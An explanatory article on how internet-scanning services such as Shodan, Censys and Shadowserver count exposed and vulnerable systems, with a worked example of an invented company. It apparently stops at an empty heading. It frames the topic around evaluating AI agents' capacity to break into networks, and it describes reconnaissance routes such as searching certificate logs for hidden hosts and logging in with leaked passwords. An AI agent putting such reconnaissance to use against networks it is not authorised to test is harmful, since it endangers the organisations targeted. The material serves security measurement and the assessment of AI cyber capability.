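# Internet-facing exposure measured by scanning services, and what it means for AI agents breaking into networks

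## What is internet-facing exposure, and who counts it?

An internet-facing exposure is a service that anyone on the public internet can reach, whether or not it has a flaw. Examples include company websites, login pages for staff working from home, industrial controllers connected directly to the internet, and machines their owners have forgotten. An organisation's exposures together make up its external attack surface. A handful of scanning services count these systems by continually probing internet addresses, and they publish or sell what they find. Their totals often run to millions and are easy to misread, because a system can be counted without being open to attack.

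### Addresses, ports, services and banners

Pellam Tiles, an invented wholesaler with eighty staff, has four machines connected directly to the internet. Each needs an address, a number to which other machines send data. The older form of address, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion of them, few enough for a scanner to try them all, while the newer IPv6 allows far too many for that. Pellam's website is at 203.0.113.10. Its virtual private network (VPN) gateway, at 203.0.113.11, checks a remote worker's login and then carries their traffic into the office network over an encrypted connection. The gateway is one kind of edge appliance, a device at the border of a network. The third machine is a Windows server at 203.0.113.12, whose screen the accountant controls from home using Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP). The fourth, at 198.51.100.7, is in a cloud provider's data centre. A contractor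 set it up three years ago to try out an ordering system, and nobody switched it off.

One address can host several programs, which are told apart by port numbers from 0 to 65,535. Data for port 443 normally goes to an encrypted website and data for port 3389 to remote desktop. People who count services define a service as a program that answers on one numbered port of one address. Pellam's website answers on port 80 as well as port 443, so its four machines offer five services. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Censys* that the scanning company Censys has 794 million IPv4 services in its database, while Shadowserver, a non-profit scanning service, reports 381 million responding hosts, or machines. One total counts services and the other counts machines, so neither corrects the other. A port number also doesn't establish what kind of service is running on it, and fewer than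 3% of web services run on port 80, the port traditionally assigned to them.

When a scanner contacts a service, it usually receives some text before any login. This text, called a banner, often includes the software's name and version. Shodan, the oldest of the large scanning services, takes most of its data from banners. The example on its help page is a single line from a file server, which shows the software version, 6.00LS, and what is probably the machine's name. The banner of Pellam's forgotten test machine would show that its web server is three years out of date.

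Most of Pellam's computers do not appear in such a list. The laptops, the file server and the order database have private addresses behind a firewall that blocks connections opened from outside. Any scanner can find the test machine, but its address belongs to the cloud provider, and public address records don't mention Pellam. Working out which organisation owns or operates an address is called attribution, and it is hard for a company to do for a machine it has forgotten.

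### Five rungs between an open port and a break-in

Several conditions must be met before a service that answers a scan leads to a damaging break-in. Each can be met only if the ones before it are.

1. **Reachable.** An outsider can connect to the service.
2. **Running the affected software.** The service is a product, in a release, for which somebody has published a flaw. Such flaws normally have a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue.
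3. **Actually flawed.** This particular copy contains the flaw. It may not, because an owner can sometimes install a repair that leaves the version in the banner unchanged.
4. **Exploitable in its configuration.** An attacker can use the flaw on this machine as its owner has set it up. A flaw in an optional feature is harmless where the feature is off.
5. **Leading to something of value.** Control of the service gives the attacker data, money or a route further in.

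Suppose that Pellam's systems stand as follows.

| System | Highest rung | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Website (two services) | 1 | The software is current and has no published flaw |
| Remote desktop server | 2 | Its Windows release has a published flaw, but an update has repaired this copy |
| VPN gateway | 3 | The flaw is in a browser login page that Pellam has switched off |
| Test machine | 4 | It holds made-up orders and has no connection to the office |

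A scanning service could truthfully report that Pellam has five exposed services, or that three of them run software with a known flaw. Someone with full knowledge of the machines would add that two are actually flawed, one is exploitable, and none leads further into the network. All of these counts are correct for the same company on the same day. Headline numbers usually rely on the first two, which are by far the easiest to produce because they require only a connection and a banner.

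The ladder describes attacks through software flaws, but an attacker can also get in with a leaked password. If the accountant used the same password on another website that has leaked it, an attacker can log in to the fully patched remote desktop server and reach the fifth rung, skipping the three in between. The test machine may also be more dangerous than it looks, because the contractor could have left a file on it with the password to the real order database. A low position on the ladder means only that nobody has shown that the higher conditions hold, so it does not establish that a machine is safe.

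Real counts shrink in much the same way. In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout searched Shodan for remote desktop servers and found 1.8 million, according to ITPro's *Researchers warn millions of RDP and VNC servers are wide open*. Some were probably honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable systems to attract and record attackers. After exclusions, the researchers had 91,000 servers that they could assign to an industry. That figure shouldn't be treated as the true number of exposed company servers, since a server could be left out just because nobody could tell whose it was. Forescout warned that "exposure volume alone does not define risk", and its researchers also counted 19,000 servers vulnerable to BlueKeep, a remote desktop flaw that was already seven years old. ITPro doesn't make clear whether the 19,000 were found among all 1.8 million servers, which would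 make them about 1%, or only among the 91,000, which would make them 21%.

Shadowserver's *INFO: Device Identification Report* (2021) sorts the devices that answer its scans by maker, model and type, and its description states that it makes no assessment of whether they are vulnerable. The description also notes that there may be false positives, and that one address may look like different devices on different ports, because a router can forward each port to a separate machine. Shadowserver's *HIGH: Accessible RDP Report* lists hosts whose remote desktop service is reachable from the internet. For each host, it records information such as the time of the probe, the country, details of the encryption certificate and the type of login protection the server negotiated. It has no field for the strength of the password or for what the server is connected to, neither of which is visible from outside.

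The words "High" and "Info" in those titles indicate severity and don't correspond to rungs. Shadowserver's *Introducing Report Severity Levels* (2023) reserves "Critical" for very serious flaws that attackers are already using. Remote desktop that is reachable but still requires a login counts as "High" because such a system was meant to be internal. The grade reflects how bad the consequences could be, while the scan alone shows only that the server has reached the first rung.

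Scanners could learn more by trying passwords or running attacks, but reputable ones do neither. *A Search Engine Backed by Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced Censys, states that Censys's scanners make no login attempts, deploy no exploits and request no non-public pages. J. Alex Halderman, the University of Michigan computer scientist in whose laboratory Censys began, compared scanning to photographing houses from the pavement and said "we don't jiggle the locks" (University of Michigan, *Internet-scanning U-M startup offers new approach to cybersecurity*). For some flaws, a scanner can reach the third rung by sending a harmless request that only a flawed system answers in a certain way. The first version of Censys did this for Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. Reaching the fourth and fifth rungs generally requires an actual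 attack or the owner's cooperation.

### Who counts, and why

Shodan, the first of these services, launched in 2009. *Empirical Scanning Analysis of Censys and Shodan*, by Bennett, Abdou and van Oorschot, describes it as a commercial service from the start, meant to provide "market intelligence" about connected devices. It became known for revealing how many household gadgets and industrial control systems were open to the internet. Anyone can search it and see some of the results for free, but the full set costs money. Customers use it to see which products are popular, to judge how carefully a supplier runs its network, and to estimate how many machines a newly announced flaw might affect. Shodan also sells continuous monitoring of a customer's own addresses. It advertises more than 3 million registered users, including 89% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue.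 Bennett and colleagues found that how Shodan conducts its scans "remains unclear to the public".

Fast scanning became common in 2013 with two tools, Robert Graham's Masscan and the University of Michigan's ZMap. ZMap could try every public IPv4 address on one port in under 45 minutes, according to its *About the Project* page. According to *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024), ZMap accounted for over a third of all internet-wide scan traffic by early 2024, and its users included security companies, Shadowserver and criminals.

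Censys grew out of the same laboratory in 2015, initially to serve academic research. Until then, a researcher with a simple question about the internet had to write a scanner, negotiate with the university's lawyers and network staff, and answer complaints from the people scanned, so few groups did such work. Durumeric and his co-authors wanted to do the scanning once for everybody, and they gave the data away. They later said they had also been frustrated with existing data, which was incomplete and out of date. By 2017 the Michigan project had 5,000 registered users, many of them businesses defending their own networks, and Halderman told the University of Michigan that the team could not give them customer support. The founders set up a company that year. In 2020 Censys began to sell "attack surface management", which means finding a customer's exposures, including forgotten ones, and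 ranking them by risk. Kovacs reported in *Censys Raises $70 Million for Internet Intelligence Platform* that the company raised $70 million in equity and debt in March 2026 and that its venture funding now exceeds $149 million.

Censys changed its product as its customers shifted from academics to security staff. Academics mostly study trends, where one wrong entry doesn't matter. Durumeric and colleagues explain in their 2025 account that security staff care about the particular exposure that could let an attacker in, and that false alarms take time away from real problems. When accuracy and completeness conflict, Censys therefore favors accuracy. It has also stopped showing all its data to everyone. Attackers had used Shodan and Censys to find vulnerable services, so the company now tailors access to what each user needs.

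Shadowserver says volunteers founded it in 2004. It now has a full-time staff of about 30, according to Help Net Security's *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds*. It probes 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses on 148 ports every day. Its main product is a set of free daily reports that list the problems on a network for the people responsible for it. Pellam could subscribe and would learn about its remote desktop server the next morning, but probably not about the test machine, whose address belongs to the cloud provider. According to Shadowserver's *Alliance Funding Flyer 2025* (2025), the reports go to 201 national incident response teams, covering 175 countries, and more than 9,000 other organisations. Fewer than 1% of those organisations pay anything towards running costs of $400,000 a month. Sponsors and grants cover the rest, and a paying partner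 may influence what Shadowserver scans for first.

Organizations that count exposed machines have financial reasons both to report large numbers and to keep their lists accurate. A large number is good publicity for a company that sells exposure monitoring and helps a charity raise funds, so both are tempted to publish totals of every reachable machine. But a customer who wastes time chasing a machine that went offline last week may not renew the contract. That risk encourages companies to keep more accurate lists of what is reachable, but does little to make them measure anything beyond reachability.

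### The attacker who starts outside

Initial access is the stage of an intrusion in which an outsider first gains control of something inside the target. At Pellam, this would happen when somebody logs in to the remote desktop server with the accountant's leaked password. The server would then be a foothold, meaning a machine, account or network position inside the target from which the attack continues, perhaps towards the order database. Internet-facing exposure matters mainly for initial access. Once an intruder has a foothold, the machines behind the firewall matter more, and no scanning service has ever listed those.

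The distinction has become important for judging AI agents, which are AI models that plan and run tools over many steps with little or no human help. Researchers measure how well agents can attack networks by placing them in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. Many of these tests give the agent a foothold at the start, so success shows what it can do after initial access, but not whether it could have got in by itself. A natural reply is that getting in is easy, since scanning services find millions of exposed systems.

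How much do the counts support that reply? An agent starting with only Pellam's name would first have to find the four addresses, one of which is registered to somebody else. A search engine subscription might be enough for the next two rungs. The agent would then have to discover that the website is secure, that it can't reach the VPN gateway's flaw and that the test machine offers no way further in, and then think of the accountant's password.

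## How does a scanner find services, and how many does it miss?

A search engine for exposed systems can show an intruder or a defender only the services in its database. Most of these engines publish little about how they build their databases. Censys is the exception, and its methods are described most fully in a 2025 paper by Durumeric and colleagues, all of whom worked for the company. They estimate that at any given time Censys lists 98% of services on the ten busiest ports, but 62% of services across all 65,536 ports.

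### From a probe to a record

Censys finds services in two stages, and the first looks for ports that respond. Most internet connections open with a three-part exchange called a TCP handshake, in which one machine asks to connect, the other agrees and the first confirms. Censys, like ZMap, sends only the opening request, to one port of one address after another in a scrambled order, and keeps no list of the replies it is waiting for. Keeping no list makes it practical to send millions of probes a second, but it also means the scanner can't tell a closed or silent port from one whose reply got lost. Some services use UDP, a simpler method with no handshake, so Censys looks for them by sending a message suited to the service it expects on that port.

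A positive reply doesn't prove that a service is there. A very small number of machines respond on every port with nearly identical content, and in a scan of all ports these fake services outnumber the real ones. Censys therefore publishes nothing from the first stage and passes the responding ports, about 950 million a day, to the second.

In the second stage, the scanner identifies the service that is running. It first waits for a greeting, which some services send unprompted. It then tries the protocol officially assigned to that port, followed by other common requests, such as one for a web page. Even an error can identify the protocol, since a mail server replies to a web request with a mail error. Once Censys has recognised the protocol, it completes a full exchange and saves the result. It can do this for about 200 protocols.

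A scanner that skips the full exchange can badly overcount a service. Shodan labelled a service as CODESYS, which is software for industrial controllers, if it was on port 2455 and its reply contained the words "operating" and "system". In August 2024 that rule produced 216,000 results, mostly ordinary web servers. Durumeric and colleagues could confirm about 2,600 as CODESYS.

Sources disagree about how far the engines go at this stage. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, ran 28 honeypots for a year and recorded the traffic from Censys, Shodan and two Chinese engines, FOFA and ZoomEye. They report that all four attempted anonymous logins, which need no password, and sent databases commands to list their contents. Durumeric and colleagues write that Censys never tries to bypass a login. Both accounts could be true, since an anonymous login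 bypasses nothing, but the behaviour Wu and colleagues describe goes further than the 2015 promise to make no login attempts.

Censys next turns the replies into a structured record, dropping details that change with every connection. It identifies the software version and device maker only when a user looks up the record, by comparing the saved replies with just over 10,000 known patterns, such as a page title that only one router model uses.

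Services disappear, so Censys repeats the second stage at least once a day for each service on an IP address. It scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, and if a service doesn't answer one site, the others try over the next 24 hours. Censys marks the record as pending removal after the first failure and deletes it after 72 hours. For services seen in the last 60 days, it keeps trying the old location in case they return. The 72-hour wait keeps a brief network fault from making a service vanish and reappear, which might cause a customer's software to open a new repair job each time, but a longer wait would leave more false alarms in the list. If Pellam Tiles shut down its forgotten test machine on a Monday, Censys might still list it on Thursday.

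### Sweeping every port

ZMap takes 45 minutes to scan one port across all of IPv4. At that speed, scanning all 65,536 ports would take more than five and a half years. Censys therefore scans some ports more often than others. Every day it scans about 100 of the ports that respond most often and about 100 more whose assigned protocols are of interest. It scans the networks of known cloud providers on 300 ports at least daily, because machines there come and go quickly. A slower background scan covers every port on all networks.

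The speeds in the paper are enough to check how long that sweep takes:

- Censys sends 26.5 million probes a second using 17 gigabits a second, so a probe takes about 640 bits.
- The background sweep has about 8 gigabits a second, enough for 12.5 million probes.
- About 3.7 billion addresses with 65,536 ports each make roughly 240 trillion combinations.
- At 12.5 million a second, these take about 225 days, or between seven and eight months.

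The paper gives nine months, which is close. It also states that the sweep tries 100 random ports on each address daily, but at that rate a full sweep would take almost 22 months. The bandwidth implies about 290 ports a day.

Data from GreyNoise, a company that records scanning traffic, support the higher figure. In November 2024 GreyNoise put 24 new sensors online and counted the different ports that each scanning service probed in a week. Censys probed 36,056 and Shadowserver 19,166. If Censys had probed 290 random ports a day on each sensor, the 24 sensors together would have recorded about 34,000 different ports, compared with about 15,000 at 100 a day.

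A sweep that takes most of a year will miss many services that exist for only a few weeks. Censys tries to find these sooner by predicting where they are. Several dozen statistical models learn from earlier scans which ports, software, networks and places tend to go together. For example, an internet provider might give its customers a router with a settings page on an unusual port. After scans had found a few hundred of these pages, the models would predict more on the same port at the provider's other addresses. *Towards Better Internet Citizenship* proposed a similar idea in 2016, concentrating repeat scans on the networks where earlier scans had found the most machines. For four protocols, this saved a large share of the traffic and lost little coverage.

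Prediction works best when many machines are set up the same way. If Pellam's contractor had picked port 48,123 for the test machine arbitrarily, there would be no pattern to learn, and Censys would probably have to wait for the background sweep. Its data on uncommon ports are therefore likely to contain too many mass-produced devices and too few one-off setups. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they can't explain exactly why a particular service is in the data. They suggest that researchers who need a representative sample run their own random scan. Prediction also misses many services. In 2021 an academic system called GPS found a set of services that barely overlapped with Censys's.

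Moving a service to a nearby port doesn't hide it. Wu and colleagues found that the engines look for remote desktop on ports 3388 and 3390 as well as on its usual port, 3389.

### How many services Censys lists

A scanner's coverage is the share of online services that it lists, and its accuracy is the share of its listed services that are actually online when checked. Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of what is online. Durumeric and colleagues approximated one by using ZMap to scan a random sample of address and port combinations for a week from 20 August 2024. Of the 4.1 million services they found, Censys already listed 98% of those on the ten busiest ports, 97% of those on the busiest hundred and 62% of those on all ports.

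The paper's stated sample size doesn't fit its estimate that Censys lists 62% of live services. If the sample covered 0.1% of all combinations, as the paper says, the 4.1 million services in it would mean more than 4 billion on the internet, and the 730 million live services that Censys lists would be only 18% of them. But a week of scanning at the stated speed of 1 gigabit a second would cover about 0.4% of combinations, which implies about 1 billion services. That is much closer to the roughly 1.2 billion implied by the 62% figure. Perhaps the sample was larger than stated, or the 4.1 million includes fake services that the researchers later removed. If the 62% figure is right, which seems more plausible, Censys is missing around 450 million live IPv4 services.

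The researchers compared Censys with rival engines by looking up the same 10,000 random addresses in each. They then contacted the listed services to see which were live, counted duplicate entries, and scaled up the results to each engine's whole database.

| Engine | Services it reports | Share that are not duplicates | Accuracy | Estimated live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 100% | 92% | 730 million |
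| Shodan | 810 million | 100% | 68% | 550 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 65% | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 99% | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 63% | 49% | 270 million |

ZoomEye reports more than four times as many services as Censys but has fewer than half as many live ones. Stale records account for most of the difference. Internet providers move customers between addresses and cloud servers may exist for only hours, so an old record often points to an address where the service no longer runs. Some of ZoomEye's records were more than three years old. According to Censys' *The Importance of Poppin’ Fresh Data*, Censys had scanned all its listed services within the previous two days, compared with 25% of Shodan's and 0.7% of ZoomEye's. Anyone working through a list from Shodan can expect about one entry in three to have no live service.

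In the same test, coverage was lower on less popular ports. The percentages below are shares of the live services that at least one of the five engines had found.

| Ports | Censys | Shodan | FOFA | ZoomEye | Netlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten busiest | 96% | 80% | 63% | 82% | 63% |
| Rest of the busiest hundred | 92% | 40% | 62% | 54% | 27% |
| All others | 82% | 10% | 43% | 26% | 3% |

This comparison counts only services that at least one of the five engines found, which is why Censys can score 82% on the least popular ports but only 62% overall against the random sample. In the blog post *Censys, Ten Years Later*, Censys gives the 82% as its coverage "across all 65K ports" and leaves out the 62%. Someone who read only the post would think Censys misses 18% of services, while its own researchers estimate that it misses 38%.

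Each engine also lists services that the others miss. Censys listed 96% of Shodan's live services and 90% of those in FOFA and ZoomEye, while the other engines listed between 39% and 57% of Censys's.

New services take time to appear in any scanning engine's results. In September 2024, the Censys researchers set up 100 honeypots on Google's cloud and timed how long Censys and Shodan took to first connect. For remote desktop, Censys took seven and a half hours on average and Shodan about four days. Censys runs extra scans of cloud networks, which helped it in this test, so the gap may be smaller for a server in an office like Pellam's.

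### What outsiders found when they checked

Censys staff designed, ran and published this evaluation, and their product came first on nearly every measure. Independent evidence covers part of what they tested, and it supports the figures for Shodan better than those for Censys.

The closest check on accuracy is *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology. The researchers took 104,930 services that Shodan had listed in the first three weeks of July 2024 and contacted them in five rounds over the following weeks. About 73% answered in a typical round, close to the 68% that Censys estimated for Shodan. The two samples differ because the Delft researchers used only recent records of services that Shodan had tagged with a known flaw. Their result makes the low score for Shodan believable, but they didn't test Censys's score of 92%.

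Shodan recorded more addresses infected with DeadBolt than Censys did. DeadBolt is ransomware that locked network storage devices and put its ransom note on their login pages, where scanners could read it. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) compared the infected addresses in the two engines and found 43.1% in both, 45.5% only in Shodan and 11.4% only in Censys. Censys had fewer than half of the infected addresses that Shodan had, far below 96%. The comparison covered one kind of device more than a year before Censys's own test, and the two sets of records may not cover the same period.

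Much of that disagreement probably arose because devices changed internet addresses. Each ransom note contained a bitcoin payment address, which stays the same when the device moves to a new internet address. When cases are counted by payment address, 79.2% were in both engines. Censys's records held 6,147 internet addresses but only 4,014 payment addresses, so adding up internet addresses over several months can count the same machine more than once.

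If Censys's description of its daily checks is right, its data is fresher now than when outsiders last measured it. In 2020 Bennett and colleagues changed the text of a web page every day on five cloud machines, producing 235 versions. Censys captured 25 of them and Shodan 19. Both engines made the versions they captured searchable within 24 hours of the change, but Censys fetched each page only about once every five days. In earlier experiments cited by Huang and colleagues, Shodan took 19 days in one case and up to 31 in another to find all the new devices.

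### Networks that block scanners

The coverage figures so far leave out any service that doesn't respond to any of the scanners. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Origin of Scanning*, showed how much a scan's results depend on where it comes from. In late 2019 they scanned all of IPv4 simultaneously from universities in five countries, from Censys and, in one round, from a commercial cloud provider. They ran three rounds each for ordinary websites, encrypted websites and SSH, a protocol for logging in to servers remotely.

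A scan from a single place missed between 1.6% and 8.4% of ordinary web hosts and between 8.3% and 18.2% of SSH hosts. About half of the misses were temporary, many of them caused by short network faults. Sending a second probe right after the first rarely helped, because the same fault usually blocked both. Scanning from two or three well-separated places raised coverage of web hosts to 98% or 99%.

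Deliberate blocking lasts longer, and it affected Censys most because Censys scanned far more often than the others. Censys reached 92.5% of web hosts, while the university scanners averaged 97.2%. Censys couldn't reach 27% of the hosts in South Africa or 43% of those in Bangladesh. Some networks block whole countries instead of particular scanners. More than 100 American networks, mostly belonging to small financial, healthcare and utility companies, couldn't be reached at all from Brazil.

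These percentages are out of date because Censys has since spread its scanning over three continents. The extra sites help with faults and country blocks, but they help less when a network blocks Censys wherever it scans from. Scanning harder would find fewer services because it provokes more blocking, as Durumeric and colleagues point out. Internet scanning grew 30-fold between 2015 and 2024, according to *Have you SYN me?*, so network owners already have a lot of it to block.

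Blocking Censys gives an owner little protection from attack, because the block only stops Censys's known addresses and an intruder can connect from a different one. The service may also still appear in other search engines. Wu and colleagues identified 1,407 addresses that scanning services were using, and found that FOFA typically replaced its own every three months.

A firewall that accepts connections only from a short list of approved addresses keeps out intruders as well as scanners. In *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis*, Barbieri, Conti and colleagues (2020) sampled a month of traffic at an exchange in north-eastern Italy where internet providers connect their networks. They found 168 machines sending industrial control traffic, and Shodan listed fewer than 2% of them. Approved-address lists probably explain much of the gap. Machines protected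 this way shouldn't be counted among the services that scanners miss, because a stranger can't reach them and so they aren't internet-facing exposures. Three-quarters of the industrial machines used no encryption, however, so someone who can intercept their traffic could still read or alter it.

### IPv6 and sites that need a name

A single office network normally receives 2<sup>64</sup> IPv6 addresses, and Censys, using its entire capacity, would need about 22,000 years to try one port on each. *XMap* (2026), which describes a scanning tool for both IPv4 and IPv6, says that an effective way to scan all of IPv6 "remains elusive". Yet by August 2025, 46.5% of Google's users were reaching Google over IPv6.

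Scanners have to find live IPv6 addresses by other means. Censys collects them by looking up website names and has begun to predict others, but Durumeric and colleagues left IPv6 out of their evaluation. Guessing also works to some extent, because administrators who number machines by hand tend to start at 1. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (2025) recorded scans reaching several monitored networks and found that 90% of scanners tried at least one of these low numbers. Scanners can also collect addresses through time servers, because computers reveal their addresses when they regularly contact these servers to set their clocks. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) found scanners that collected addresses this way and then probed them, checking the remote desktop ports about every three days.

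Durumeric and colleagues consider the gap in IPv6 coverage tolerable. They argue that most services with an IPv6 address also have an IPv4 one, and that an attacker would be unlikely to find the rest. The claim about overlap is reasonable for company servers, but the claim about attackers is weaker now that scanners can collect addresses from time servers, at least for machines that use one.

Scanning by address can also miss websites. A hosting company can keep thousands of sites on one address, and a browser states the name of the site it wants when it connects. A scanner that knows only the address gets an error or a default page. Most web services have to be requested by name, according to Durumeric and colleagues, and they are not among the 794 million services that Censys counts by IPv4 address. Censys lists them separately and has to learn their names first. It gets many from public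 logs of encryption certificates, which record the name of almost every site that obtains one, and others from links between sites and from commercial records of name lookups. It refreshes its data on these sites at least monthly, not daily.

Pellam's forgotten ordering system could easily be such a site. If the contractor set it up to answer only to the name orders-test.pellam.example, a sweep of the cloud provider's addresses would find a web server but no sign of the ordering system. If the contractor also obtained a certificate for that name, though, the name would be in a public log. An intruder could then find it by searching the log for "pellam", without scanning any addresses.

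## How far can a count of vulnerable systems be trusted?

Even a recent record that a service is online doesn't show whether the service has a flaw. Scanning services look for flaws in two ways. Banner-based detection infers a flaw from the version that a service reports. Payload-based detection sends a harmless test request, as the first version of Censys did for Heartbleed. Shodan relies on banners for nearly all the flaws it tracks, and when Huang and colleagues tested a sample of those detections in 2024, they could confirm very few. They confirmed a much larger share of payload-based detections, but that method missed many vulnerable systems.

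### Reading the version or testing for the flaw

Banner-based detection needs no contact with a machine beyond the original scan. The scanning service reads the product and version from the banner, converts them to a standard name from a public dictionary, and looks up which CVEs list that name. The same software can do this for thousands of flaws. For payload-based detection, somebody has to study each flaw and write a safe test, which the scanner then sends to every machine that might have the flaw. In 2024 Shodan tracked 8,199 CVEs by banner and only 38 by payload. It labels banner results "unverified" and payload results "verified", and warns that the unverified ones "can have significant false positives".

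Software with an old version number has often been repaired. Linux distributors, which package free software for their customers, commonly copy a security fix into the release a customer already runs without changing its main version number. Engineers call this backporting, and a banner-based check will usually flag the repaired copy anyway. Pellam Tiles's updated remote desktop server could be flagged for a similar reason. A banner also doesn't show the software's settings. Version 2.4.49 of the Apache web server, for example, has a well-known flaw that doesn't affect machines left on the default settings.

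Mistakes in the catalogue cause missed vulnerabilities as well as false alarms. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 207 flaws in Siemens industrial equipment. For 15% of the flaws, the written description named affected devices that were missing from the machine-readable list, so a scanner relying on that list would miss those devices.

Many owners hide their software's version. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* examined sites built with WordPress, a popular publishing tool written in the programming language PHP. Censys could read both the WordPress and PHP versions on only about 316,500 sites, and says the vast majority don't show both. About 30% of those 316,500 sites had a current PHP release. That percentage may not hold for the rest, because an owner who hides version numbers may also be more careful about updates.

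Payload-based detection avoids most of these problems, but a negative result doesn't prove that a system is safe. A firewall rule may block the test request before it reaches code that is still flawed.

Scanning services often mix the two methods in one list. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021), whose description dates from November 2026, covers dozens of problems in web services. Shadowserver tests directly for exposed folders of program code by requesting a file from the folder, but it relies on the software version for some flaws in Fortinet and Citrix edge appliances. It tags every copy of the Zimbra email software with a build date before 26 July 2022 and warns of possible false positives. Shadowserver also reads the version for one flaw in VMware's server management software, while Shodan counts its own check for the same CVE as verified, so two lists under one CVE number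 may measure different things.

### What happened when researchers tested Shodan's detections

Huang and colleagues compared Shodan with Nuclei, a free scanner for which volunteers write payload-based tests. They chose 37 CVEs that both covered. Shodan detected 17 of these by payload and 20 by banner.

The researchers first tried the volunteers' tests on deliberately vulnerable copies of the software and repaired several that failed. All 20 tests in the banner group eventually worked. The researchers could validate only three of the 17 tests in the payload group, because software such as Microsoft's Exchange email server is very hard to set up for testing.

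They then turned to the 104,930 services they had used to check Shodan's accuracy. Shodan had tagged each of these with at least one of the 37 flaws, and the researchers took at most 15,000 services per flaw. In each of the five rounds, between 28 July and 17 August, they ran the 37 tests on every service that answered. They discarded results that changed between rounds, which left 81,681 services, and compared the remaining results with Shodan's tags from the same three weeks.

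Shodan's payload-based detections were mostly right. For 11 of the 17 flaws, Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of them. But for 10 flaws Nuclei found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable services as Shodan did, and across the group it made 13,275 more detections. The clearest case of Nuclei rejecting Shodan's detections was Bitbucket, a program for storing code, where it rejected almost all of them. People running Bitbucket can block attacks on the flaw by turning off public access, but Nuclei's test needs public access to work, so many of those machines may have been unpatched but protected.

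The banner-based detections did far worse. For 18 of 21 flaws, including two that Shodan checks both ways, Nuclei's results contradicted more than 95% of the detections. Shodan describes unverified results as a starting point for further investigation. Huang and colleagues dispute even that, because someone who checked every entry on the banner-based list would waste a lot of time and still miss most of the vulnerable services that Nuclei found.

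Shodan can be right about a machine's software even when Nuclei contradicts it. An unrepaired copy of Apache 2.4.49 on its default settings contains the flaw, so it reaches the third rung of the ladder from an open port to a break-in, but nobody can exploit it with those settings. Shodan would report a flaw there and Nuclei would not. For five of the 18 flaws, Nuclei's test found no vulnerable service anywhere in the sample. All five tests had worked on the demonstration copies, but they may fail on machines with different settings. The 95% therefore shows how rarely a banner-based tag led to a flaw that a standard test could trigger. The share of machines running unrepaired code could be higher than the share these tests confirmed.

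Huang and colleagues also report that, for the two flaws Shodan both infers from banners and tests for directly, no service appeared in both the verified and the unverified list. They take this as proof that Shodan's own scans contradict its banners. But the lists would never overlap, however accurate the banners were, if Shodan keeps one label per flaw for each service and changes it from "unverified" to "verified" when a test succeeds. The comparison with Nuclei is much stronger evidence against the banners.

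Some of Shodan's apparent misses may come from slow rescanning. Shodan had tagged all 104,930 services in July, but had current tags for only 34,351 during the comparison. Some services had gone offline, but more than half of those still answering had no current tag. The researchers had allowed three weeks because earlier work put Shodan's longest gap between scans at around 15 days. If some gaps were longer, some services counted as found only by Nuclei would be ones Shodan had recognised a few weeks before.

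Shodan probably missed other vulnerable services too, but the study can't show how many it never tagged, because every service in the sample came from Shodan's own results. The study also provides little evidence about edge appliances, such as VPN gateways and routers. The banner group contains none, and four of the 17 flaws in the payload group affect them. Nuclei's test for one of those four, in F5's BIG-IP load balancer, returned an error on about two-thirds of the services it reached. Version numbers may be a better guide for edge appliances, because their makers usually deliver fixes as a complete release with a new number, but this study didn't test that.

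Other scanning services had similar problems. Nuclei and ONYPHE, a competitor of Shodan, both covered ten of the flaws. For eight of them, Nuclei confirmed more than 95% of ONYPHE's detections but found up to 104 times as many vulnerable services. In a direct comparison, Shodan and ONYPHE disagreed about more services than they agreed on for eight of ten flaws.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows which machines on the open internet are vulnerable, so a disagreement between two scanners doesn't show which one is wrong. To get round this, Huang and colleagues put 43 containers (self-contained copies of a program with its settings) online for a week. They built 19 to be vulnerable to one of ten flaws and 24 to be safe. Four of the safe containers reported the same version as a vulnerable one, but were safe because the researchers had patched them, applied a workaround or left a risky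 feature off.

Two measures summarise the results: precision, the share of flagged systems that have the flaw, and recall, the share of flawed systems that are flagged. Both concern flaws, unlike accuracy and coverage, which concern whether a service is online and listed.

| | Nuclei | Shodan | ONYPHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable containers flagged | 15 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 4 of 4 |
| Safe containers wrongly flagged | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 1 of 5 |
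| Containers with no result | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Precision | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Recall | 79% | 75% | 100% |

ONYPHE's scores cover only nine containers because it tracks two of the ten flaws. Shodan's recall of 75% excludes three vulnerable containers for which it produced no result, even though the researchers had twice asked it to scan them. Someone relying on Shodan to find vulnerable machines would have missed those three too, and counting them lowers its recall to 12 out of 19, or 63%.

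All three false alarms were for safe containers that had the same version number as a vulnerable one. One of Shodan's two false alarms was for a flaw that it marks as verified. The researchers recorded the incoming traffic to see how this could happen. On one common web port, Nuclei sent 1,774 different requests and Shodan sent eight. They saw no Shodan request aimed at a particular flaw, although Shodan supposedly tests for five of the ten by sending a payload. Shodan may therefore sometimes mark a flaw as verified based on an ordinary reply.

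A precision score from one group of machines can't be assumed to hold for another. Shodan reached 86% precision here, but on the internet Nuclei contradicted nearly all its banner-based detections. One reason for the difference is that half of the ten flaws here were in the payload group, where Shodan does better. The mix of machines also helped, because only four of the 24 safe containers had misleading version numbers, while the other 20 ran releases without the flaw. On the internet, repaired or harmless copies with an old version number may greatly outnumber vulnerable ones, and each is a potential false alarm.

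### Correcting a headline count

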